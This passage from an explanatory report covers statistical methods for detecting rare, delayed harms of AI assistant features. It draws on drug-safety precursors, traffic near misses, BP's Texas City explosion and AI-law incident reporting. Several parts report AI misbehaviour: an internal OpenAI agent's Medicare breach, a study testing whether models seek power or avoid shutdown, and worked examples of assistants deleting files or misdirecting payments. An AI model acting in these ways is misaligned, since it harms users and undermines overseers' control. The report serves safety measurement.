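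OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It told the agency it had no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

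This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it was not part of a product experiment, so the case can't be used to estimate how often released products do such things. But it does show how delay can leave a harm out of the data. A 14-day experiment that began on the day of the breach would have ended on 3 July, 40 days before the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. Analysts who fitted a surrogate index in July would have recorded the run as harmless, and perhaps as successful research.

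Undiscovered losses would matter less if both groups missed the same share of them, since the company would underestimate the harm but still see which group had more. But a feature that acts without asking may also make its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose control users discover 90% of their losses within a year, because they remember approving the action, and treatment users discover 45%. The company would record 18 losses in each group and conclude that the feature was safe, although it had doubled the true number from 20 to 40. A surrogate that predicted no difference between the groups would then look well validated.

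### Does rarity make surrogates more useful?

Defenders can reply that surrogates help most when outcomes are rare, because Athey and colleagues found that an index gains the most precision in those cases.

Defenders of the index are right that it is more precise than counting losses directly. In the assistant example, if the older records are plentiful, the index predicts a change of −2 losses per million with a standard error of less than 0.1. Counting losses for a year gives +20 with a standard error of 7.7. The company would need about 6,000 times as many users to match the index's precision by counting.

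But the index is wrong by 22 losses per million, more than 200 times its standard error. More users would shrink the standard error but not this bias. The year-long count's typical error is about a third of the index's. The index would be more accurate than the count only if its bias were below 7.7 losses per million, which is more than a third of the control group's rate. An index could meet that standard for a feature that affects losses in familiar ways, but the company can't tell on day 14 whether this is such a feature.

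On day 14, the year-long count doesn't exist yet. The company could estimate the year-long difference by multiplying its 14-day difference by 20, assuming that 5% of losses are discovered in that time. This gives +20 on average, but with a standard error of about 35, so it is typically further from the truth than the index. A formula that weights the proxy and the outcome by their past reliability, like the one tested at Netflix, would put almost all the weight on the index.

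A method can have a smaller average error than another and still be a worse guide to whether a feature does harm. In this experiment, the index would predict fewer losses in almost every repetition, while the treatment group would have more early losses than the control group in about 61% of repetitions.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the surrogate is a step towards the failure, such as a payment that the assistant nearly sent to the wrong account. Such near misses would be rarer than completed tasks, so they would give a less precise index. But a feature that made wrong payments more likely would probably also cause more near misses, whereas completed tasks have little to do with how payments go wrong.

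## Early warnings of rare harm that have been made to work

A precursor is an observable event that lies on the causal path to a rare harm and happens more often than the harm, such as an assistant nearly sending a payment to the wrong account. If one near miss in a hundred ends in a loss, a company can count near misses during a short experiment and divide by a hundred to estimate the number of losses. Drug regulators and traffic engineers have used this method for decades, because they also have to judge risks before many people have died.

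### Hy's law

In the fifty years before the FDA published its guidance for drug developers, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), liver injury was the most common single reason for withdrawing drugs over safety. Most of the drugs withdrawn for this reason caused death or a liver transplant in at most 1 patient in 10,000. Developers typically test a drug on 1,000 to 3,000 people before they apply for approval, so they will probably not see any such cases.

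Drug trials do detect milder liver injuries. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood, where a routine test can measure them. But raised enzymes alone are a poor warning of severe injury. The Alzheimer's drug tacrine raises them in up to half of patients without causing severe injury, and aspirin and statins can raise them too.

The physician Hyman Zimmerman noticed that patients with this kind of injury did much worse if they also had jaundice: between 10% and 50% of them died. Jaundice comes from a build-up of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes from the blood. The liver can normally remove far more bilirubin than it needs to, so levels rise only when the injury is extensive. Regulators turned Zimmerman's observation into a rule known as Hy's law, which has three parts:

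- More people in the drug group than in the control group have aminotransferases (ALT or AST) at least three times the upper limit of normal.
- At least one of these people also has total bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without the raised alkaline phosphatase that would suggest a blocked bile duct.
- Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

The FDA estimates that severe injury, meaning death or a transplant, is about a tenth as common as Hy's law cases. The painkiller bromfenac shows how the calculation works. In its longer trials, 2 of 1,195 people had both raised enzymes and raised bilirubin, which gives

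(2 / 1,195) × (1 / 10) ≈ 1 severe injury in 6,000 people.

The FDA approved bromfenac in July 1997, but only for short-term use. Doctors prescribed it for longer, reports of liver failure followed, and the drug left the market in June 1998. Later estimates put the rate of acute liver failure at around 1 in 10,000. The predicted rate was close to this partly by luck, because it was based on only two cases and its 95% interval runs from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,700.

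A trial without any Hy's law cases can also put an upper limit on the rate of severe injury. If an event happens to 1 person in n, the chance that 3n people include no case is about e⁻³, or 5%. A developer who finds no Hy's law cases among 3,000 closely monitored people can therefore be 95% confident that their rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the one-in-ten ratio holds, severe injury is rarer than 1 in 10,000. Showing this by counting severe injuries would require 30,000 people.

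The table applies the same calculation to two other drugs in the guidance.

| Drug | People exposed | Hy's law cases | Predicted rate of severe injury | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troglitazone (diabetes) | 2,510 | 2 | 1 in 13,000 | Approved in 1997, withdrawn in 2000 after numerous reports of liver failure |
| Ximelagatran (blood clots) | about 7,000 | 13 | 1 in 5,400 | At least one death from liver injury in the trials; never sold in the US |

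In 2009 the FDA knew of no drug that had produced Hy's law cases and then proved safe in a larger population. That record is impressive, but developers also abandon drugs because of such cases, and then nobody learns whether the alarm was false. For example, the blood pressure drug tasosartan was abandoned after a single case.

### Where the liver warning falls short

The precursor can also appear late. In short trials of ximelagatran after joint surgery, liver enzyme rises were no more common in patients on the drug than in the comparison group. In trials that lasted more than 35 days, 7.6% of patients on ximelagatran had these rises, compared with 1.1% on warfarin. The rises typically appeared one to six months after treatment began, so a two-week trial would have missed both them and the harm they warn of.

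A warning about a drug may also do little for the individual patient. The FDA analysed 94 reports of liver failure in patients taking troglitazone. In 19 of them, the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month, the recommended interval between tests.

The conversion ratio depends on who is in the data. Devarbhavi and Andrade (2025), in *Natural History of Idiosyncratic Drug‐Induced Liver Injury and Prognostic Models*, report that more than 10% of people who met the criteria in various registries died or needed a transplant. In a study of a general population, 2% of those who met the criteria at diagnosis developed acute liver failure. One likely reason for the difference is that specialist registries attract sicker patients. Weber, Mircheva and colleagues (2026), in *Aspartate aminotransferase and model for end-stage liver disease reliably predict mortality*,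 cite a similar gap for drug-induced liver injury in general, with death rates of 1–6% in population studies and 9–13% in registries. With a ratio of 2%, bromfenac's two cases would have implied 1 severe injury in 30,000 people instead of 1 in 6,000.

According to *Biomarkers in DILI*, most people who meet the criteria recover fully. This matters to a doctor judging one patient's risk, but it does not make the rule less useful for judging a drug. Missed cases are a bigger problem, since in the population study the criteria at diagnosis identified only 68% of the people who later had acute liver failure.

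Hy's law works for drugs that kill liver cells directly, but some drugs harm people in other ways. Fialuridine caused only modest liver injury at first. Over several months it destroyed cells' ability to produce energy, and patients' organs failed. A regulator who applied Hy's law to a drug like this could be falsely reassured.

### A longer QT interval

The QT interval on an electrocardiogram is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate electrically and reset for the next beat. Many drugs lengthen it by blocking a potassium channel in heart cells. This can set off torsade de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that sometimes kills. Torsade is usually too rare to appear in trials before approval, so developers measure the QT interval instead. Under E14, an international guideline from 2005, a dedicated QT study is negative if it rules out an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds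 or more in the interval corrected for heart rate, which is normally about 400 milliseconds.

Regulators have no equivalent of the one-in-ten ratio for QT prolongation. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often lengthens the QT interval a great deal but seldom causes torsade. The usual explanation is that it also blocks other channels, which makes the dangerous extra beats less likely. Regulators therefore can't estimate from a positive QT study how many deaths to expect, though a negative study is fairly reassuring. A company that abandoned every drug with a positive result would lose some safe and useful ones.

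The QT interval lies on the causal path, and researchers understand the mechanism well. But there is no stable conversion from milliseconds to deaths, because drugs with the same effect on the interval differ in what else they do to the heart.

### From near misses to crashes

A traffic conflict occurs when two road users will probably collide unless one changes course or speed. Engineers measure in seconds how close the conflict came to a crash, with zero meaning a crash. Time to collision is how long the two would take to hit each other if they kept the same course and speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there.

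A count of near misses does not by itself give the likelihood of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Engineers get from one to the other with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a common version of the method:

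1. For each encounter between two vehicles, record the shortest time to collision.
2. Choose a threshold of h seconds and keep only the encounters that came closer than that. The threshold should be low enough that moving it a little hardly changes the fitted curve.
3. Measure how far below the threshold each of these encounters fell, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the results. The theory shows that this family of curves describes the extreme end of a very wide range of distributions. It has a scale σ, for how spread out the values are, and a shape ξ, for how quickly the tail dies away.
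4. Extend the curve to zero seconds. The probability that an encounter below the threshold becomes a crash is (1 + ξh/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. Scale the result up from the hours observed to a full year.

The method doesn't require anyone to observe a crash, which makes it attractive for new junctions, but the answer can depend heavily on the fitted shape. As an invented example, suppose a junction has 2,000 encounters a year below a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and the scale is 0.4.

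| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter becomes a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.0 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.03 |
| −0.27 | 0 | 0 |

With a negative shape, the curve ends at a fixed point. In the last row it ends just before zero seconds, so the model gives crashes a probability of zero. A few hours of video could easily be too little to tell these three shapes apart.

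### Checks against crash records

Liu, Prato and Markkula tested the method on five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, and compared the predictions with police records for 2021–2023. When they fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded crash rates. When they pooled the five hours and fitted one curve, three of the five did. At one junction, which averaged one crash a year, the first approach predicted 1.79 crashes a year and the second predicted 0.01 from the same simulated encounters.

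The intervals were wide because there were few crashes. For a junction with one crash a year, the interval ran from 0.2 to 2.9. The first approach had an average error of 0.61 crashes a year, and assigning all five junctions their average rate would have been equally accurate. The test shows that the method can give sensible totals without any crash data, but it provides little evidence on whether the method can distinguish a dangerous junction from a safe one.

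The simulation also produced crashes, but counting them gave absurd results. At a junction with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, the simulated crashes implied 47,304 a year. The driving model had learned from recordings with many near misses and hardly any crashes, so it could imitate near misses much better than crashes.

In an earlier test with real traffic, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed junctions in Indiana for eight hours each, measured post-encroachment times and estimated the number of right-angle crashes over four years. The table shows five of the twelve junctions they analysed.

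| Estimated crashes in four years | Recorded crashes in four years |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 6 |
| 9.6 | 7 |
| 35.6 | 18 |
| 387 | 7 |
| 0 | 7 |

The estimate of 387 probably came from rush-hour queues that backed up into the junction. Vehicles crossed each other's paths within a second or two of each other, but slowly and with little danger. These gaps looked the same in the data as those left by a driver who runs a red light, although the two kinds lead to crashes in quite different ways. The researchers tried to filter out the slow crossings but evidently left too many in.

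In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), the same researchers report that estimates for seven of the twelve junctions fell within the range implied by crash records. They blame the short observation period for much of the uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records. Even if that is right, longer observation would narrow the intervals but would not correct a mistake about which gaps are dangerous.

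### Falling injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, called it one of the country's most serious workplace disasters.

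Before the explosion, BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rates. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel said BP had wrongly taken this as a sign that its refineries were also managing "process safety" acceptably. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself. A 2007 US Department of Energy advisory says that BP's reliance on injury rates created a "false sense of confidence".

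Injury rates have several features of a good surrogate. They are objective, available every month and related to safety, and injuries are far more common than explosions. But most workplace injuries are things like falls, cuts and strains, while a refinery explodes because flammable material escapes from its equipment. Handrails and protective gloves reduce injuries but don't prevent explosions. A company may neglect its equipment because its injury figures look good.

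Small leaks and failed alarms would have been better candidate precursors, since a large release often begins with such faults. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators. Treating a fall in complaints about clumsy emails as evidence that an AI assistant handles payments safely would be the equivalent of BP's mistake.

### Forecasting behaviour that a test has not shown

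A developer might test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to estimate which rare behaviors the larger number of queries will produce.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. The "elicitation probability" of a query is the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Reading one response shows a developer only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but knowing that the chance was 1 in 10,000 gives a warning even if the behaviour never occurred. The developer can calculate this probability directly from the model for a specific response, but has to sample many responses to each query to estimate it for a general kind of behaviour.

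Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test. In the tail of many distributions, the score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. They fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight line means that it shrinks by another third each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller.

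| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test elicited it more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

For questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most extreme. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer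 to release the model.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether standing instructions, such as a request to act as a medical or sales assistant, would lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. When no instruction in the small sample had this effect, their forecasts of how often it would occur were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. However, the model only chose between two written answers, and they caution that it might behave differently outside multiple-choice questions.

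The forecasts apply only to larger numbers of the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues say that data from a small trial release can help make the test queries realistic but cannot account for changes over time. This seriously limits their use for predicting delayed harm, since people may give an assistant riskier tasks as they come to trust it.

### Making a rare output common

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address a different source of rare failures, the randomness in a model's responses. They keep the query fixed and estimate how often the responses lead to a particular event. If the event occurs once in 100 million responses, a developer who simply samples responses will need about 100 million to see one case.

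Their solution is importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the event is common and then correcting for the change. They adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the altered model often produces the event. If p(y) is the probability of a response y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one, then

probability of the event = average over the altered model's responses of [p(y)/q(y) if the event occurs, 0 otherwise].

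Suppose the altered model produces the event in 20% of its responses, and each of these responses is 20 million times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is then 0.2 / 20,000,000, or 1 in 100 million.

The main danger is that the altered model learns only some of the ways the event can happen. If it learns one of two equally likely ways, the estimate will usually be half the true probability, and an ordinary sample will not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the altered model for moving too far from the original, and adjust the penalty as they go.

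They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the computation needed to alter the model. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The larger of the two models they tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and neither model was acting on anyone's files or accounts.

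To use this method, a developer has to define the event by the model's output. A program can check whether an assistant issued a command to delete a folder. It is harder to check whether the owner still needed the folder, or whether an invoice was forged, because that depends on facts outside the output.

### Near misses for an assistant that acts

For the assistant in the invented example, a near miss could be a deletion blocked by a permission check, a payment the user reverses the same day, or a confidential file sent to the wrong person but withdrawn by the user before anyone opens it. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues connect model outputs to losses that people later suffered, so their methods can estimate how often such events happen but not what share of them end badly. A company would have to learn that share from its own incident records.

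If it could, the benefit would be large. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every severe loss, all of which become known immediately. The table shows the expected counts in a 14-day experiment with a million users per group.

| | Control | Treatment | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe losses that come to light | 1 | 2 | 1 (1.7) |
| Near misses | 77 | 153 | 77 (15) |

The difference in near misses is five times its standard error, so the company would almost certainly notice it. Dividing the difference by 100 and scaling it from 14 days to a year gives the correct answer of 20 additional losses per million users. With groups of this size, the company needs about 31 near misses per loss to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With ten per loss, the ratio in Hy's law, it would need about 3 million users in each group.

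This calculation assumes that the feature changes the number of near misses and nothing else. In general, let N be the number of near misses, r the share that become losses, and B the number of losses that happen without a near miss. The feature's effect on losses is then

change in losses = (old r × change in N) + (new N × change in r) + change in B.

A company that counts near misses can estimate only the first term. That estimate is right only if the other two terms are close to zero and the company knows the old r.

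The last term is small if nearly all the harm passes through the precursor. At Texas City it did not, because an explosion can happen without a worker falling first. With Hy's law it mostly does, but the population study suggests that doctors who apply the criteria only at diagnosis miss about a third of acute liver failures.

The middle term is small if the conversion ratio is stable, which is the hardest condition for a new AI feature to meet. Suppose the feature that removes confirmation requests doesn't affect how often the assistant attempts a wrong action and changes only the point at which people catch it.

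| Per million users a year | Control (assistant asks first) | Treatment (assistant acts without asking) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions attempted | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong actions refused at the request for confirmation | 1,900 | 0 |
| Wrong actions carried out and then undone | 80 | 1,960 |
| Severe losses | 20 | 40 |

The company could reasonably call any of the first three rows near misses. Counting attempts suggests that the feature makes no difference, counting refusals suggests that it eliminated the problem, and counting actions that users had to undo suggests that the problem grew more than twentyfold. The problem actually doubled. All three precursors are on the causal path, and each would have predicted the harm well for a feature that changed only how often the assistant made mistakes.

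Knowing the mechanism helps a company choose between them. This feature removes a safeguard, so the company should ignore refusals and measure what happens after the point where the safeguard used to be. The number of wrong actions carried out rises from 100 to 2,000, which correctly signals danger but exaggerates it, because most of the additional mistakes are obvious and users quickly undo them. An event closer to the loss, such as a payment the bank recovered only after several days, would probably have a steadier conversion ratio, but it would also be rarer, so the experiment would have to be larger. Regulators made a similar trade-off when they added bilirubin to the enzyme test.

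Changes in monitoring can also distort the count. A better permission check blocks more deletions, so the assistant looks more dangerous even though it has become safer. The FDA describes a related problem in drug trials, where close monitoring leads doctors to stop a drug early, so the most extreme enzyme levels never appear.

A company can estimate the conversion ratio only by counting actual losses. Researchers in Spain and Sweden estimated the one-in-ten ratio by looking at people who already had liver injury, from many different drugs, and counting how many died or needed a transplant. They did not need a separate large trial of each drug. A company could likewise follow up near misses from many features, which requires far fewer people than the trial-level validation described in the previous chapter. It would need roughly 100 severe losses to know the ratio to within about 20%. At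 20 losses per million users a year, that means following 5 million users for a year.

The company would also have to look for losses without a recorded near miss, or it would never learn how large B is. If a feature changes how mistakes become losses, as in the table, the old ratio is only a starting point. The company can measure the new ratio only by continuing to count losses among people who have the feature, usually after launch.

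## Launching on a surrogate and measuring the outcome afterwards

The FDA often approves a drug for a serious condition because it improves a surrogate, before anyone knows whether it helps patients. This procedure, called accelerated approval, dates from the AIDS crisis. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to see whether patients live longer, feel better or function better. The FDA grants full approval if they do and can withdraw the approval if they don't (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*).

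On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew its approval of the drug Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer. The confirmatory trial had failed to show that patients lived longer, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026).

### How provisional approvals have turned out

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had confirmed a benefit for 60% of the drug uses with accelerated approval, 14% had lost their approval, and trials were still running for the other 26%, according to *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* by Ronnebaum, of the consultancy Precision AQ. Of the decided cases, about one in five ended in withdrawal. The share was slightly higher for cancer drugs, at 31 of 133, according to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*.

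A drug whose benefit has been "confirmed" may not have been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a finding on cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. Of those that later gained full approval, a third had not been shown to improve either outcome.

Good results also tend to come first. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials that showed a large benefit took a median of 2.3 years, and the others took 3.9. Judging a recent group of drugs only by its finished trials would therefore be too optimistic. Withdrawals can take even longer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 withdrawn cancer approvals that were based on trials without a control group. They stayed in force for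 five years on average, and one lasted ten.

The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported that 54% of 177 confirmatory trials for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 missed their due date. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* counted 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late. One reason for the delays is that patients who can already get the drug from their doctor have little incentive to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* notes that recruitment is especially hard for rare diseases, which have few patients. Since a reform in late 2022, the FDA has been able to require manufacturers to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval.

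### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how a provisional approval can end without establishing whether the drug works. Its manufacturer, Biogen, cancelled the drug's clinical trials in March 2019 after an unfavourable independent report, according to a staff report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022). The trials had measured dementia symptoms over 78 weeks. AAFP's *Should the FDA have approved aducanumab?* explains that neither trial found a benefit from the low dose, and only one suggested a benefit from the high dose.

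Ten of the FDA's eleven advisers voted against approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in November 2020. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, and three advisers resigned. Accelerated approval is normally used before outcome data are available. In this case the data existed but were unconvincing, and the FDA relied on the surrogate, plaque reduction, instead.

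The FDA required a new trial, called ENVISION, to settle the question. In January 2024, Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the trial (Biogen, 2024). The company said its reasons were unrelated to safety or efficacy, and that it had considered the time and money ENVISION would take. A manufacturer that gives up on a product loses its main reason to finish measuring its effects. Similarly, a software company that replaces a feature after six months could close the experiment before measuring the outcome.

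### Harm that appears after approval

A surrogate for a drug's benefits can miss its harms. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug Avastin, which won accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Patients given the drug did not live longer, partly because the treatment itself caused some deaths. The manufacturer appealed, and the drug kept its approval for this use until late 2011.

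The FDA also orders safety studies for drugs with ordinary approval, and these can stall too. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 although some of the agency's experts objected, partly because there was little safety data. It ordered a 300-patient study to look for liver damage, among other things. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

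Tavneos may be an unusually bad example. In July 2026 RAPS's *Study* reported that manufacturers had completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined, though many of those studies could have been late.

### Keeping a control group after launch

A software company can imitate a confirmatory trial by launching a feature to almost everyone and withholding it from a small random group. For example, a company with 100 million users might do this with the assistant that acts without asking, which raises severe losses from 20 to 40 per million users a year. The table shows how long the company would need for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming it learns of losses as soon as they happen.

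| Users kept without the feature | Time needed | Additional losses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 months | 1,300 |
| 5 million | 7 weeks | 260 |
| 10 million | 4 weeks | 130 |

A larger control group gives an answer sooner, so it withholds hardly any more benefit in total. In all three cases, the control group goes without the feature for about 700,000 user-years (one user-year is one person for one year). A company that keeps its control group tiny so that more users benefit still withholds almost as much benefit in total, and it lets many more losses happen.

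This advantage disappears if the harm is slow to appear. If an assistant's mistakes begin in month five, researchers can't detect them before then, even with a control group of 10 million. Withholding the feature from 10 million people for a year also loses ten times as much benefit as withholding it from 1 million.

The company also has to maintain two versions of its product, which Sigerson and colleagues list among the main drawbacks of long experiments. It can reduce this work by withholding all of a team's new features from one group. That would show whether the features together had increased losses, but not which one caused the increase.

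Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* of survivorship bias, which arises when analysts measure only the people who remain. Someone whose assistant deletes a year of work may well cancel the subscription. If analysts count losses only among current subscribers, they miss the worst cases, and miss more of them in the group with the feature. They need to follow everyone they assigned, including people who have left.

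Losses can also spread from one group to the other. An assistant with the feature might delete a folder that its user shares with a colleague in the control group. If a quarter of the additional losses fall on other people in this way, the control group's rate rises from 20 to about 25 per million, and the measured effect shrinks from 20 to 15. Assigning whole workplaces instead of individuals would prevent most of this spread, but the company would need more users, because people in the same workplace tend to have similar risks.

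If the team revises the feature during the comparison, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the versions, which may be enough to decide whether to keep the feature.

### Releasing a feature in stages

Companies often release a feature to a small share of users first and then to more. Suppose a company gives a feature to 1% of its users for two weeks, to 10% for the next four weeks, to 50% for four more, and then to everyone. If it picks the users at random, those still waiting form a control group until the full release.

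The first stage would give it almost no information, since a million users would have about 1.5 severe losses in two weeks with the feature, compared with 0.8 without it. By the end of the second stage, it would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting the increase, after about 16 additional losses, far fewer than with an immediate launch. However, most users would wait at least six weeks for the feature.

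But this again depends on finding losses quickly. If each loss took three months to discover, the feature would reach all 100 million users in week 10, before anyone had found the first loss. Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and a company that doesn't know how long that is can easily choose stages that are too short.

Companies often launch first to staff or volunteers, who tend to know the product well and may catch mistakes that others would miss. A low rate of losses among these early users is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low for everyone else.

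### Following users after the experiment ends

It takes fewer resources to end the experiment after 14 days and keep checking on the participants. This can work well for harms that begin during the experiment and come to light later, such as a folder deleted on day three or a standing permission to pay invoices. It can also work for lasting changes in ability, which researchers have measured with a surprise test weeks after people used a chatbot.

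Two weeks of use is too little to detect the increase in severe losses. Even if the company eventually discovered every loss that occurred during those 14 days, it would need about 30 million users in each group.

The comparison also depends on what the company does after day 14. If it launches the feature, the control group gets it too. A year after the experiment began, one group has had the feature for 52 weeks and the other for 50, so they should have nearly the same number of losses. If the company instead switches the feature off for everybody, the follow-up will measure the lasting effect of two weeks' use, which could be much smaller than the effect of permanent use.

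### Using surrogates to sharpen a measured outcome

Some outcomes are expensive to measure. For example, a company could record how 100,000 programmers in each group use a coding assistant, but might be able to test only a tenth of them on what they can do without it.

Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, propose using surrogates as a supplement to the outcome in this situation. Every participant has surrogates, and some people in both groups also have a measured outcome. If the company picks those people at random, a simple version of the estimate for each group is

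average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) among those measured.

Suppose a surrogate index based on usage logs predicts average test scores of 70 with the assistant's new feature and 68 without it. The estimated effect is a gain of 2 points. But among the programmers who take the test, those with the feature score 5 points below their predictions on average, and those without it score as predicted. The corrected averages are 65 and 68, so the feature lowers scores by 3 points.

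The second term corrects the prediction, so the method doesn't need surrogacy. Kallus and Mao instead assume that the outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that whether the company measures someone's outcome depends only on things it has recorded, such as the person's group and surrogates. Random selection ensures this if the people selected take part. If programmers who have forgotten how to code avoid the test, the estimate will be biased.

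The gain in precision depends on how well the surrogates predict the outcome and how many outcomes are missing. In the simplest case, without user characteristics, Kallus and Mao's formulas imply that surrogates reduce the variance of the estimate by

R² × (1 − r),

where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the surrogates explain and r is the share of people whose outcome the company measures. If the logs explain half the variation in test scores and a tenth of the programmers take the test, the variance falls by 45%. That is as good as testing 1.8 times as many people. With surrogates that explain only 6% of the variation, like those in the subscription example, it falls by about 5%.

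A weak surrogate therefore helps only a little here, whereas a surrogate index gains the most precision from weak surrogates because it assumes surrogacy.

For severe losses, surrogates help more in choosing whom to investigate. The company can investigate some users at a higher rate than others, as long as it knows each user's chance of selection and gives more weight to those with a low chance. Among a million control users, about 2,000 a year would have a near miss. The company could investigate all 2,000 and a random 1% of everyone else, or about 12,000 people. If every loss follows a near miss, it would find all 20 losses, whereas it would most likely find none by investigating 12,000 people chosen at random.

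If five of the 20 losses happened without a near miss, the 1% sample would miss all five about 95% of the time. Each one it did find would count as 100 losses. The estimate would be right on average but extremely noisy, so even with a small random check, you still need to know how harm happens.

Kallus and Mao's method also can't be used on day 14 to estimate the effect on an outcome that takes a year to observe, because it requires outcome data from at least some people.

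### What the law requires after launch

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law targets extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assistant's payment to the wrong account falls far below these thresholds.

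New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU AI Act comes closer to continuous measurement. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until December 2027. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. An ordinary office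 assistant would usually not count as high-risk, but the duty for general-purpose models might cover the model behind it.

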